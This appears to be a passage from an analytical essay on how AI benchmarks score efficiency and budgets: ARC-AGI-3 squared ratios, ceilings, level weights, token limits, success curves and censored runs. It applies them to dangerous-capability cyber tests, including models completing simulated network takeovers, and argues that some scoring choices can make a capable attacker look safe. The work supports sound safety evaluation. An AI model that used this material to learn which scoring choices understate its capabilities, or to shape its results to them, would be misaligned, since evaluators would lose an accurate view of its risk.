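Now that some systems complete almost everything, ARC Prize defends counting actions on slightly different grounds. It argues that the number of actions measures how much experience of a new environment a system needs before it can succeed there. Most other benchmarks that consider efficiency measure computing cost.

This argument is a good one when the test measures learning. It also applies to some dangerous tasks, such as guessing a password when the account locks after a few attempts. It applies less well when attackers can practise on their own copy of the target's software for as long as they like and use the real network only once they know what works. The argument also supports reporting the number of actions, which evaluators can do without squaring that number or combining it with completion.

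GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the penalty may no longer affect scores much. At its highest effort setting, and with its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved. It now describes a "binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works, and otherwise fails. If that were true everywhere, the exponent would hardly matter, since almost every completed level would earn nearly full credit.

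The runs in bp35 show that a system can succeed slowly. One of them solved eight of nine levels but lost more than half of its possible score for slowness. Such systems may be uncommon among the newest models in puzzle games, but it is especially important that a danger test scores them correctly.

*Witness* (2026), another set of puzzle games, adopts the same squared ratio and 115% ceiling. It normally compares an agent's step count with a reference count for each level, but it also reports a version that uses the smallest possible number of steps. This version is much stricter because a player who is still discovering the rules will almost inevitably waste some moves.

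For a set of mazes called AGI Maze, Rodionov uses RHAE70, a variant of the ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). RHAE70 compares the number of actions an agent takes with a chosen fraction of the benchmark's reference budget. Cutting a reference to 70% of its size leaves a slow agent with 49% of its previous credit for the same performance.

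## Score ceilings and level weights

A slowness penalty sets how much credit a slow success loses. A score ceiling sets how much a fast one can gain: it is the most credit that a level or task can earn, however few actions the system used. ARC-AGI-3 has one ceiling for each level and another for each game. If h is the human reference and a is the AI's number of actions, ARC Prize computes a score in two steps:

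level score = the smaller of (h ÷ a)² and 1.15, or 0 if the AI never completes the level

game score = the smaller of the weighted average of the level scores and the weighted share of levels completed

Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all games.

The game score is capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), a paper about an agent that plays these games, explains that this completion cap stops bonuses on early levels from making up for levels the AI never completed. Suppose an AI completes the first four of five levels and earns 115% on each. Its weighted average is 1.15 × 10/15, or 76.7%, but the completed levels carry only 10/15 of the weight, so its score is capped at 66.7%.

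A system needs only about 7% fewer actions than the human to reach the level ceiling, because the squared ratio equals 1.15 when a = h ÷ √1.15, or about 0.93h. If the human reference is 100 actions, 93 are enough, and if it is 10, 9 are enough.

Agent C, the invented agent that finishes all five stages of the attack with a tenth of the human's actions, scores 115% on every stage but 100% overall. An agent that finishes with exactly as many actions as the human also scores 100%, even though it gives a security team 500 chances to notice it and Agent C gives only 50. Being ten times faster than the human doesn't raise the score of an agent that completes everything, although being ten times slower lowers it by 99 points.

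### Scores without a ceiling

Removing the ceilings would show how fast Agent C is, but it would also reward speed on harmless work. Suppose an agent maps the network in 10 actions instead of 100 and then stops. The first stage carries 1/15 of the weight, and the squared ratio is 100, so without ceilings the agent would score 667%, while an agent that carried out the whole attack at human speed would score 100%. With both ceilings, the first agent scores 6.7%. ARC Prize gives a similar reason for the level ceiling, that no single level should dominate a game's score.

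*Witness*, the set of puzzle games that borrows the ARC-AGI-3 formula, shows what happens to real models. Each model played 17 private games five times, and the researchers computed scores over the first five of each game's 20 levels, both with and without the two ceilings:

| Model | Score with ceilings | Score without ceilings | Average levels completed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 36.4 | 156.3 | 4.87 |
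| Opus 5 | 30.6 | 210.9 | 4.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 224.1 | 4.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 182.7 | 4.58 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 106.2 | 2.39 |

Fable 5 ranks first with ceilings and fourth without them. Opus 4.8 scores above 100 without ceilings, although it completed fewer than half of the first five levels on average, because a few very fast completions more than made up for all the levels it failed.

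These ratios are extreme partly because the human players who set the reference spent many moves on the early levels working out the rules, so a model that guesses the rules quickly can beat them by a wide margin. When the researchers told Opus 5 the rules of eight other games in advance, it scored 97.8 with ceilings and 356.2 without them.

Another solution is to compare the agent's number of actions with the smallest number possible. No agent can beat that minimum, so the score needs no ceiling. By this stricter measure, Opus 5 scores 21.2 and Fable 5 scores 20.9, which is practically a tie.

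### Why ARC Prize raised the ceiling

The level ceiling was originally 100%. ARC Prize found that some human testers beat the reference by a wide margin on every level except one, and still scored below 100% because of that level. ARC Prize therefore raised the ceiling to 115% so that high scores on some levels could offset a low score on another.

Suppose a player is fast on the first four levels of a five-level game but needs 20% more actions than the reference on the last. The player's score on the last level is (1/1.2)², or 69.4%. The score for the whole game was 89.8% under the old ceiling and is 99.8% under the new one.

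The change also altered what a perfect score means. In the same five-level game, the last four levels carry 14/15 of the weight, so a player who earns 115% on each of them already has more than 100%. They only need to complete the first level, in any number of actions, to get a perfect score. A player who instead earns 115% on each of the first four levels can take up to 19% more actions than the reference on the last level, which weighs the most, and still get a perfect score. ARC Prize wrote in the same announcement that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median human on every level. This was true under the old ceiling but is no longer guaranteed. In a danger test, an attacker could then get a perfect score despite one very slow stage, perhaps one that took long enough for defenders to catch them.

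### What the ceiling hides

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much information a ceiling can remove. In the run where it beat the human reference on 96% of levels, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize. Without a ceiling, its average credit per level would have been more than 400%, but its actual score was 98.6%. A system that completed every level with only 7% fewer actions than the human would score 100%, higher than Astra, despite being far less efficient on average.

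ARC Prize argues that these results show why a benchmark should measure efficiency as well as completion. The argument is sound, but the evidence comes from a plot of Astra's action counts. The combined score gives little more information than a completion rate would for a system this fast.

Researchers working on these games have started to report other figures beside the score. *VISTA* reports that its software, using Claude Opus 5, scored 100.00 on the 25 public games with a total of 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human reference of 17,135. Another system, Tycho, also scored 100.00 with each of two models, so you can't tell from the score which of the three combinations of system and model was the most efficient.

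Total actions can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol used 10,619 actions with the benchmark's standard harness, well below the human total, but it scored 13.33 and many of its runs stopped before the end of the game. A low total indicates efficiency only when the systems being compared have completed the same levels.

Courtis and colleagues report that their agent, using GPT-5.5, scored 84.3%, completing 176 of 183 levels and 21 of 25 games, with a perfect score on 13 games. They also list game-by-game scores for five other set-ups. On two games, five of the six set-ups tie at 100.0. Some of the tied set-ups may have used half as many actions as others.

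### Where one system lost its points

Agents that complete different numbers of levels can get almost the same mid-range score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes Sarbloh, an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on a single graphics processor. In one run, it completed 143 of the 183 public levels in 8.2 hours and scored 59.4%. An agent that completed every level but needed 30% more actions than the human would score almost the same.

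Sarbloh matched or beat the human reference on 66% of the levels it completed, and it hit the 115% ceiling on 62%, so very few levels fell between matching the human and earning the maximum.

Banwait divides the 40.6 points that the run lost into three parts:

- 20.1 points for levels it never reached, because it was stuck on an earlier one;
- 9.2 points for the levels on which it got stuck;
- 11.3 points for extra actions on completed levels.

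Incomplete games caused 72% of the loss. Without any penalty for slowness, the run would have scored 70.7%, still below its plain completion of 78%, mainly because a stuck agent always misses the later levels, which carry more weight. The 11.3 points lost to slowness are a net figure, since bonuses from fast levels offset part of the loss from slow ones.

Banwait attributes the failures to false beliefs about what the objects on the screen are and do, and his recordings offer some support. Sarbloh restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it completed. In one game, it declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more. But the agent's main visual aids, a map and a written description of the scene, were off in this run. A second run with them on scored 63.5%, only 4.1 points higher. There was one run of each kind,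 and some other settings differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss was due to poor perception.

A breakdown like Banwait's would be useful for any combined score in a dangerous capability evaluation. It shows whether a system failed to finish or just took too long, and evaluators can compute it from records they already have.

### How weights change the ranking

A level weight is a level or stage's share of the total score. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because early levels work as tutorials, while later ones test whether the player has mastered the game.

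The choice of weights can decide whether Agent A or Agent B ranks first. With the unsquared ratio, Agent A earns 25% on every stage, so its total is 25% whatever the weights are. Agent B's total is the combined weight of the two stages it finishes. That total is 20% with the ARC-AGI-3 weights, which puts Agent B below Agent A, and 40% with equal weights, which puts it above.

| Weights of the five stages | Agent B | Agent A, plain ratio | Agent A, squared ratio |
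|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 9.7% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 3.3% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 25% | 6.25% |

With a squared ratio, Agent A comes first only if each stage counts at least about 2.4 times as much as the one before it. Steep weights can correct the order of the two agents, but they cannot raise Agent A's score. Even when only the last stage counts, an agent that completes the attack every time gets 6.25%. If the threshold for concern were 50%, evaluators would clear that agent.

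Weights based on a stage's number also depend on how evaluators divide the task. Suppose they split the first stage, mapping the network, into three smaller steps. The attack now has seven stages with weights of 1 to 7, and Agent B completes the first four. Its score rises from 20% to 10/28, or 36%, although it does the same things as before. Agent A still gets 25%, so the order flips again. Simulated networks that award points for each step of an attack can have the same problem.

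The number of levels also affects scores in the puzzle games. The last level carries 29% of the weight in a game with six levels and 18% in a game with ten. In *Witness*, which has 20 levels, the first five carry only 7% of the weight. Fable 5 leads when the score covers only those five levels. GPT-6 Astra Pro leads by 12.8 to 8.3 when the score covers all 20, and it completed the whole game in 10 of its 85 runs, compared with 2 for Fable 5. If a danger test had results like these, evaluators should worry more about the model that finishes more often.

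### Difficulty is different from harm

ARC-AGI-3 gives harder levels more weight. This makes sense in a test of learning, where a harder level is better evidence of skill. A danger test needs weights that reflect harm, and the hardest step of an attack may not be the most harmful one. Breaking into a well-defended network can take great skill and do little damage by itself. Once an attacker has an administrator's password, deleting every backup may take only a few simple commands. Weighting these steps by difficulty would give most of the credit to the break-in, even though the deletion does more harm.

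Harm is harder to estimate than difficulty, which evaluators can measure by counting how many people or models complete a stage. To set weights for harm, they have to judge how much worse it is for an attacker to control every machine than to control one, which depends on whose network it is and what the attacker wants. Two reasonable experts could choose weights from different rows of the table above and rank the agents differently. Evaluators who use weights should therefore publish the results for each stage so that readers can apply their own weights.

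Weights can also affect how developers build their systems. Sarbloh has 25 games in progress but can run only ten at a time, so Banwait wrote a scheduler that favours the games with the highest expected gain in points. It calculates the value of finishing the current level as the level's weight multiplied by (25 ÷ (25 + actions already spent))², where 25 is a typical human action count. After 100 unsuccessful actions, finishing the level is worth only 4% of its weight, though the agent may still continue in order to reach later levels. This is a sensible way to win points within nine hours. In a danger test, the same approach would make a system give up on slow attacks that it could have completed, and evaluators would record failures even though a real attacker would have no reason to follow the scoring rule.

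### Average or highest level

Evaluators can avoid weights by reporting the highest level a system reached. Agents A and C reach stage 5 and Agent B reaches stage 2, so A and C rank above B, which is the right order for judging danger. A slow success counts as much as a fast one, so the highest level doesn't separate Agent A from Agent C. Evaluators who want to measure speed have to report it separately.

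Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) express this approach mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimate a system's danger as the most severe level that any test detects. They acknowledge that evaluators could use another summary, such as the median, but choose the maximum because organisations running these tests want to notice dangerous capabilities as early as possible.

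The estimate is a lower bound, because a system may be able to do something worse that no test revealed. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests. If the system's true level is T and r(u) is the sensitivity at severity u, then

probability that the estimate is y or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

The probability that every test between y and T misses falls as the total sensitivity over that range rises. If the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout a range of 5 units, the probability that all the tests miss is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

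Bova and colleagues use invented numbers to show why evaluators need tests well above the threshold as well as near it. In one scenario, testing is fairly weak but uniform across the scale, and evaluators have just under a 10% chance of still not noticing that a system has crossed the threshold by the time it reaches the top. If testing becomes much weaker a little above the threshold, that chance rises to about 40%.

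An average score suits harms that add up, such as small frauds, where the share of tasks a system completes indicates how much damage it could do. It also suits comparisons between two versions of a model, because it uses every result and one unusual run changes it little. But it is a poor way to decide whether a system has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose one system takes over one of ten test networks completely and gets nowhere on the other nine, while another completes the first two of five stages on all ten. The first system averages 10% completion and the second 40%, but only the first has shown that it can carry out the attack.

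The same results can look very different when summarized by a maximum rather than an average. ARC Prize reports how many levels human testers completed in each public game. In sp80, which has six levels, two of the 12 testers finished the game, but the average tester completed fewer than three levels. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it requires only that at least two testers have solved each one, which is close to using a maximum. It uses an average to score AI systems.

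A maximum score is only as reliable as the ranking of the tests by severity. Bova and colleagues place all dangers on a single severity scale, which is a strong simplification. A system may be expert at hacking but weak in biology, and there is no obvious way to rank tests from such different fields by severity. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting a separate maximum for each kind of harm.

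### Lucky successes

A single lucky run can determine a maximum. Bova and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a system always fails tests above its true level, which keeps the mathematics manageable. They note that false positives can occur in practice and that modeling them would be a useful extension.

*Witness* reports both the average number of levels completed and the most that a model completed in any run:

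| Model | Average levels completed (of 20) | Most levels in any run | Complete games (of 85 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.87 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 4.69 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.08 | 14 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.93 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.82 | 20 | 1 |

Judged by its best run, Grok 4.6 ties with GPT-6 Astra Pro and beats GPT-5.6 Sol, but on average it completed fewer levels than either. It finished one game in only one of its five attempts. Random guessing probably doesn't explain that success, because the designers removed levels that random play could easily solve. Grok may have found the right rule early in that run. The result shows that the model can complete such a game, but not that it will do so often.

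More runs also make a high maximum score more likely. A system that succeeds once in 85 runs on average has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 runs and a 63% chance in 85 runs. Evaluators who compare maximums should therefore give every system the same number of runs.

A simple safeguard is to require more than one success at a level before that level counts. Suppose a system can't really carry out an attack, but a quirk of the test environment lets it succeed in 1% of runs. In 12 runs, it has an 11% chance of at least one success but only a 0.6% chance of two or more. A system that can carry out the attack half the time would get fewer than two successes in only 0.3% of 12-run tests. Irregular's capability level has a similar safeguard, since it depends on the success rate at each level of difficulty staying above a chosen minimum.

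Evaluators should choose the required number before they see the results. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as one obstacle to good testing, because people may dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially near a deadline. An evaluator who sees one complete attack can read the record of the run and repeat the test, which often shows whether the success came from skill or a fault in the environment.

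The required number should also depend on the threat. A system that succeeds in one run out of a hundred is of little use to an attacker who gets only one attempt before the defenders react, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once for an attacker who can try a thousand times without being noticed.

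## Time and token limits as a hidden speed test

Even a plain success rate can depend on speed, because a run that reaches its budget limit counts as a failure. With a limit of 300 actions per stage, Agent A, which needs 400, never gets past the first stage, so its completion drops from 100% to zero. Agents B and C still score 40% and 100%.

A budget limit works like an extreme penalty for slowness, with full credit up to the limit and none beyond it. Agent A, which needs 400 actions per stage, scored 6.25% under the squared ratio in ARC-AGI-3. It would score 100% with a limit of 400 actions per stage and 0% with a limit of 399.

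The score also depends on whether the limit applies to each stage or to the whole run. If evaluators allow 1,000 actions for the whole attack, Agent A finishes two stages in 800 actions and runs out during the third. It then ties with Agent B at 40%, although Agent A was still making progress and Agent B was stuck.

Time and token limits can turn many successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a measured case from engineering, in which a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs because it used up its tokens before it had written anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. Someone who saw only the first result would probably conclude that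 the model couldn't do the work.

### Success curves

Evaluators can avoid relying on one limit by drawing a success curve, which plots the success rate against the budget allowed. They need only one set of long runs. For each run, they note how many tokens the system had used when it first succeeded, and then compute

success rate at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all runs

The same method works for actions, dollars or hours. In the invented attack, Agent C's curve jumps from 0% to 100% at 50 actions, and Agent A's at 2,000. Agent B's curve stays at 0% because it never completes the whole attack. Agent B therefore doesn't rank above Agent A at any budget, although it did under the equal-weight sum, the product and the squared ratio.

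Using a long run to estimate how a system would perform under smaller limits assumes that it would have acted the same way under those limits. METR (2026) warns that this may be false, since someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week. The power-electronics experiment showed little sign of such planning. When the instructions gave the limit as 115,000 tokens but the agent actually had 230,000, it passed 4 of 4 runs, compared with 1 of 8 on the same tasks when the limit really was 115,000. Showing the agent how many tokens it had left made no significant difference. But the samples were small, and a model that plans its token use more carefully might behave differently.

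### What a stopped run shows

If evaluators stop a run at 10 million tokens before the model succeeds, they learn only that it would have needed more than 10 million, if it could succeed at all. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Medical researchers use survival estimates to handle the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose evaluators make ten runs, five with a limit of 10 million tokens and five with a limit of 50 million. One run in each group succeeds within 10 million tokens, and two more runs with the larger limit succeed later. Counting every stopped run as a failure gives four successes in ten, or 40%. Leaving out the four runs stopped at 10 million tokens gives four successes in six, or 67%.

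The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard method in survival analysis, uses each run for as long as evaluators watched it. Eight of the ten runs were still unsuccessful at 10 million tokens. Four of those continued, and two of the four were still unsuccessful at 50 million. The estimated chance that a run is still unsuccessful at 50 million tokens is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the estimated success rate is 60%.

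Real evaluations produce data like this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a simulated network attack on which Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million.

The estimate is valid only if the decision to stop a run doesn't depend on how well the run is going. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but stopping runs because they look hopeless does not. The method also can't show what would happen beyond the largest limit. If every run has the same limit, the method produces the same result as the plain success curve.

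A run in which the system gives up or submits a wrong answer is different from one cut off by the limit, because more tokens would not have helped. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) therefore treats right and wrong answers as competing ways for a run to end. It includes an example of a small model attempting the same mathematics question three times. One attempt was right after 1,478 tokens, one was wrong after 3,032, and one was still calculating at the limit of 4,096. The model was right in half of the answers it finished but in only a third of all its attempts.

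Evaluators can report a range if they separate attacks the model quits from attacks the limit cuts off. Suppose four of ten attacks succeed, the model quits three, and three hit the limit. Without the limit, between four and seven would have succeeded, so the measured success rate of 40% is the bottom of a range that extends to 70%.

### The AI Security Institute's study

The broadest evidence on budget limits comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers that measured success curves on seven benchmarks. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on the five benchmarks outside security. For the two security benchmarks, it reused earlier AISI data on ten models for a set of short hacking exercises and five models for a simulated network attack called The Last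 Ones.

Each model made five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The security tests used only the first condition. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and they summarised older material when a conversation grew too long. To save tokens, another model ended runs that kept repeating an answer.

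| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
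| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Short hacking exercises | 71 | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | Not given; still rising for all 10 models |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1 | 10–100 million | 100 million | Not given; still rising for 3 of 5 models |

Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end, so the software benchmarks seem to benefit little. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement comes before the upper end of the usual range. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain.

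McFadyen and colleagues then asked what had improved from one model generation to the next. They looked separately at how many tasks a model could solve in at least two of its runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens it needed. Across the benchmarks, most of the progress came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings were less consistent.

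For a hacking exercise of average difficulty, the regressions imply that the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve it at least twice. On the exercises each model could solve, the newest model's success rate was 22 points higher than the oldest's, and it needed about a quarter as many output tokens. A newer model's higher success rate under a fixed limit may therefore be partly due to its speed.

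The token limit mattered most on TerminalBench. With feedback, 65.8% of runs there succeeded, 13.2% used up the token budget, and 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer. If the repeated answers were real failures, the success rate without a token limit would be between 66% and 79%. On the other four benchmarks with feedback, no more than 5% of runs used up the budget.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. Such feedback is realistic for many attacks, because an intruder usually finds out whether a password or an exploit works, but it is less realistic for questions that only an expert can check.

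The study probably understates what the same number of tokens could achieve. When the researchers divided the largest budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, average scores rose on all five benchmarks, including from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. The newest models gained less, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath.

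*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit to long runs on open-ended programming and research tasks. At first, agents improved faster by continuing a run than by starting afresh, but later the reverse was true. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones. An attacker who can recognise a success could split a budget in the same way.

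### Attacks that succeed late

Late successes are common enough in hacking tests to affect a judgment of risk. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million.

AISI and Irregular had already reported this pattern in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. The post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. With a capability threshold of 10%, the model would be below the threshold at 2 million tokens and would cross it at just under 4 million. At the same rate, the model would need a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens to gain another 25 points.

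The Last Ones shows the effect on a complete attack. Its 32 steps run from the first look around a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

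As of July, no model had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model, including one that succeeds more than half the time with 100 million. Counting completed steps would have given them some warning. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in the April tests, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps at the full budget.

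The network has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. A long attack would be riskier in a defended network, but token count is a poor measure of that risk because a model can use millions of tokens reasoning without interacting with the network.

### Time horizons

Limits also affect the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A system's time horizon is how long human experts take on the tasks that it completes at a given success rate. Evaluators record or estimate how long an expert needs for each task, fit a curve of the system's success rate against that time, and find where the curve falls to the chosen rate. METR's best-known figure uses 50%, while AISI's post from May concentrates on 80%. The post gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, meaning the model should succeed 80% of the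 time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

A time horizon does not measure how fast the system works. Digital Today, a news site, reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that might take a human expert 12 hours. A system that needed a week for the same task would get the same credit if evaluators let it run that long.

A token limit makes the score depend partly on speed. For frontier models, AISI estimates a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same change raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger limit, so if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller limit, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

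The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The 2-hour horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so a model with that horizon can still solve longer ones. With the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run. Its failures must have been on shorter tasks, and AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

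Two time horizons are comparable only if evaluators used similar limits. METR notes that its original study gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. AISI chose a limit of 2.5 million tokens, knowing that its models could do better with more. The two organisations report similar doubling times, 4.2 months for METR's software tasks and 4.7 months for AISI's earlier hacking estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the figures come from different points on the curve of success rate against tokens.

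### Why the longest tasks fail first

A fixed token limit lowers the time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a person would need for each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens.

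Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens and a ten-hour task at least 5 million. Under a limit of 2.5 million, an agent can make a false start on the one-hour task and still finish, but it will fail the ten-hour task every time, however skilled it is. The results will look as if its ability ends somewhere between one-hour and ten-hour tasks.

The real relationship may be steeper than the one in these figures. Tasks that need more tokens than the limit are missing from the data because an agent can't solve them, and most of these tasks are probably long.

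By this relationship, a token limit 20 times as large should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the frontier horizon rose only sevenfold. Models probably fail many long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens, although the suite has so few long tasks that it might not show a larger rise.

### The case for a limit

A low limit can still be useful for tracking progress. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. If two models solve every task with a large budget, a smaller budget may still separate them, but the difference may then be partly one of speed. A capability threshold usually concerns whether a system can do the harm, so two models that both solve every task should both cause concern.

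Expense is a weaker reason for limits on short hacking tasks than on longer work. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which is little compared with the five months of work spent building Zero Energy. For longer work, AISI's *More compute, more capability* cites a test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

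Evaluators can save money in other ways. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise enough and continues it where they are still uncertain. This reduces the number of runs without cutting off slow runs that might succeed.

A limit can also represent an attacker with little money. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low-budget end of a success curve shows what such an attacker could do, while the high-budget end shows what a well-funded group could do. If the threat model concerns a criminal with $10 to spend on each target, the success rate at $10 is the right figure. But the limit should be in dollars, since a fixed number of tokens gets cheaper as prices fall. An attacker with many possible targets may care more about the average cost per success than about the limit on one run.

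### Checking whether a curve has levelled off

AISI responds by reporting the whole curve of success rate against budget and checking whether it has stopped rising. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the success rate there is a lower bound on what the model can do. Readers can't make this check for most published results. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources (69%) for results on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

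To decide whether a curve has levelled off, they compare the success rate at the limit with the rate at half the limit:

growth = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts it into points per tenfold increase. Growth below 1 point per tenfold increase is treated as level, so the last doubling must have added less than about 0.3 points.

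The result of this test can depend on a single run. Five runs on each of 71 hacking exercises make 355 runs per model, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate. The curve counts as level if the last doubling adds one success, and as rising if it adds two. A model whose true success rate rises by half a percentage point in the last doubling would look level almost half the time. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five runs is enough to change the result. Evaluators should report a margin of error for the growth and use more runs near the limit.

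A curve that levels off can mean different things. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few steps, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them. A curve may also flatten because of the test set-up, for example if a time limit ends runs before they reach the token limit or the software handles long conversations badly.

For some tasks, a small budget is enough. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches at least 95% of the accuracy it has with no token limit, and stays there at every larger budget. On two sets of mathematics problems, that budget was 256 tokens, the smallest tested. On harder problems from the AIME competition, accuracy never stabilized, so no budget met the definition.

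AISI is working on something similar for agents, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". Any such budget will need regular revision, because a limit that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, found that performance levelled off in every release period it examined, but the largest useful token budget grew over time.

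In July, AISI announced a further paper on decomposing these curves. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be that paper. They argue that the smooth overall curve hides much sharper changes on individual tasks. For a single task, successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate climbs steeply once the budget reaches that range. The average looks smooth because the range differs from task to task. Even when the average is smooth, therefore, a model may go from almost never succeeding at a particular dangerous task to usually succeeding within a small part of the budget range.

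The paper also reports that a statistical model that accounts for censoring could distinguish successive model generations using only 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation allowed up to 1,300 times as many tokens in total, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. But Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may be enough to show that a model is better than its predecessor, but evaluators still need long runs to find out whether it can complete an attack that no earlier model could.

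## Cost per success

A success curve shows what a system can achieve within the budget for one run. An attacker who can start again after each failure also needs to know how much to expect to spend before succeeding. Cost per success estimates that amount by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. Like the ARC-AGI-3 score, it combines success and speed in one number, but this number has a direct meaning outside the test.

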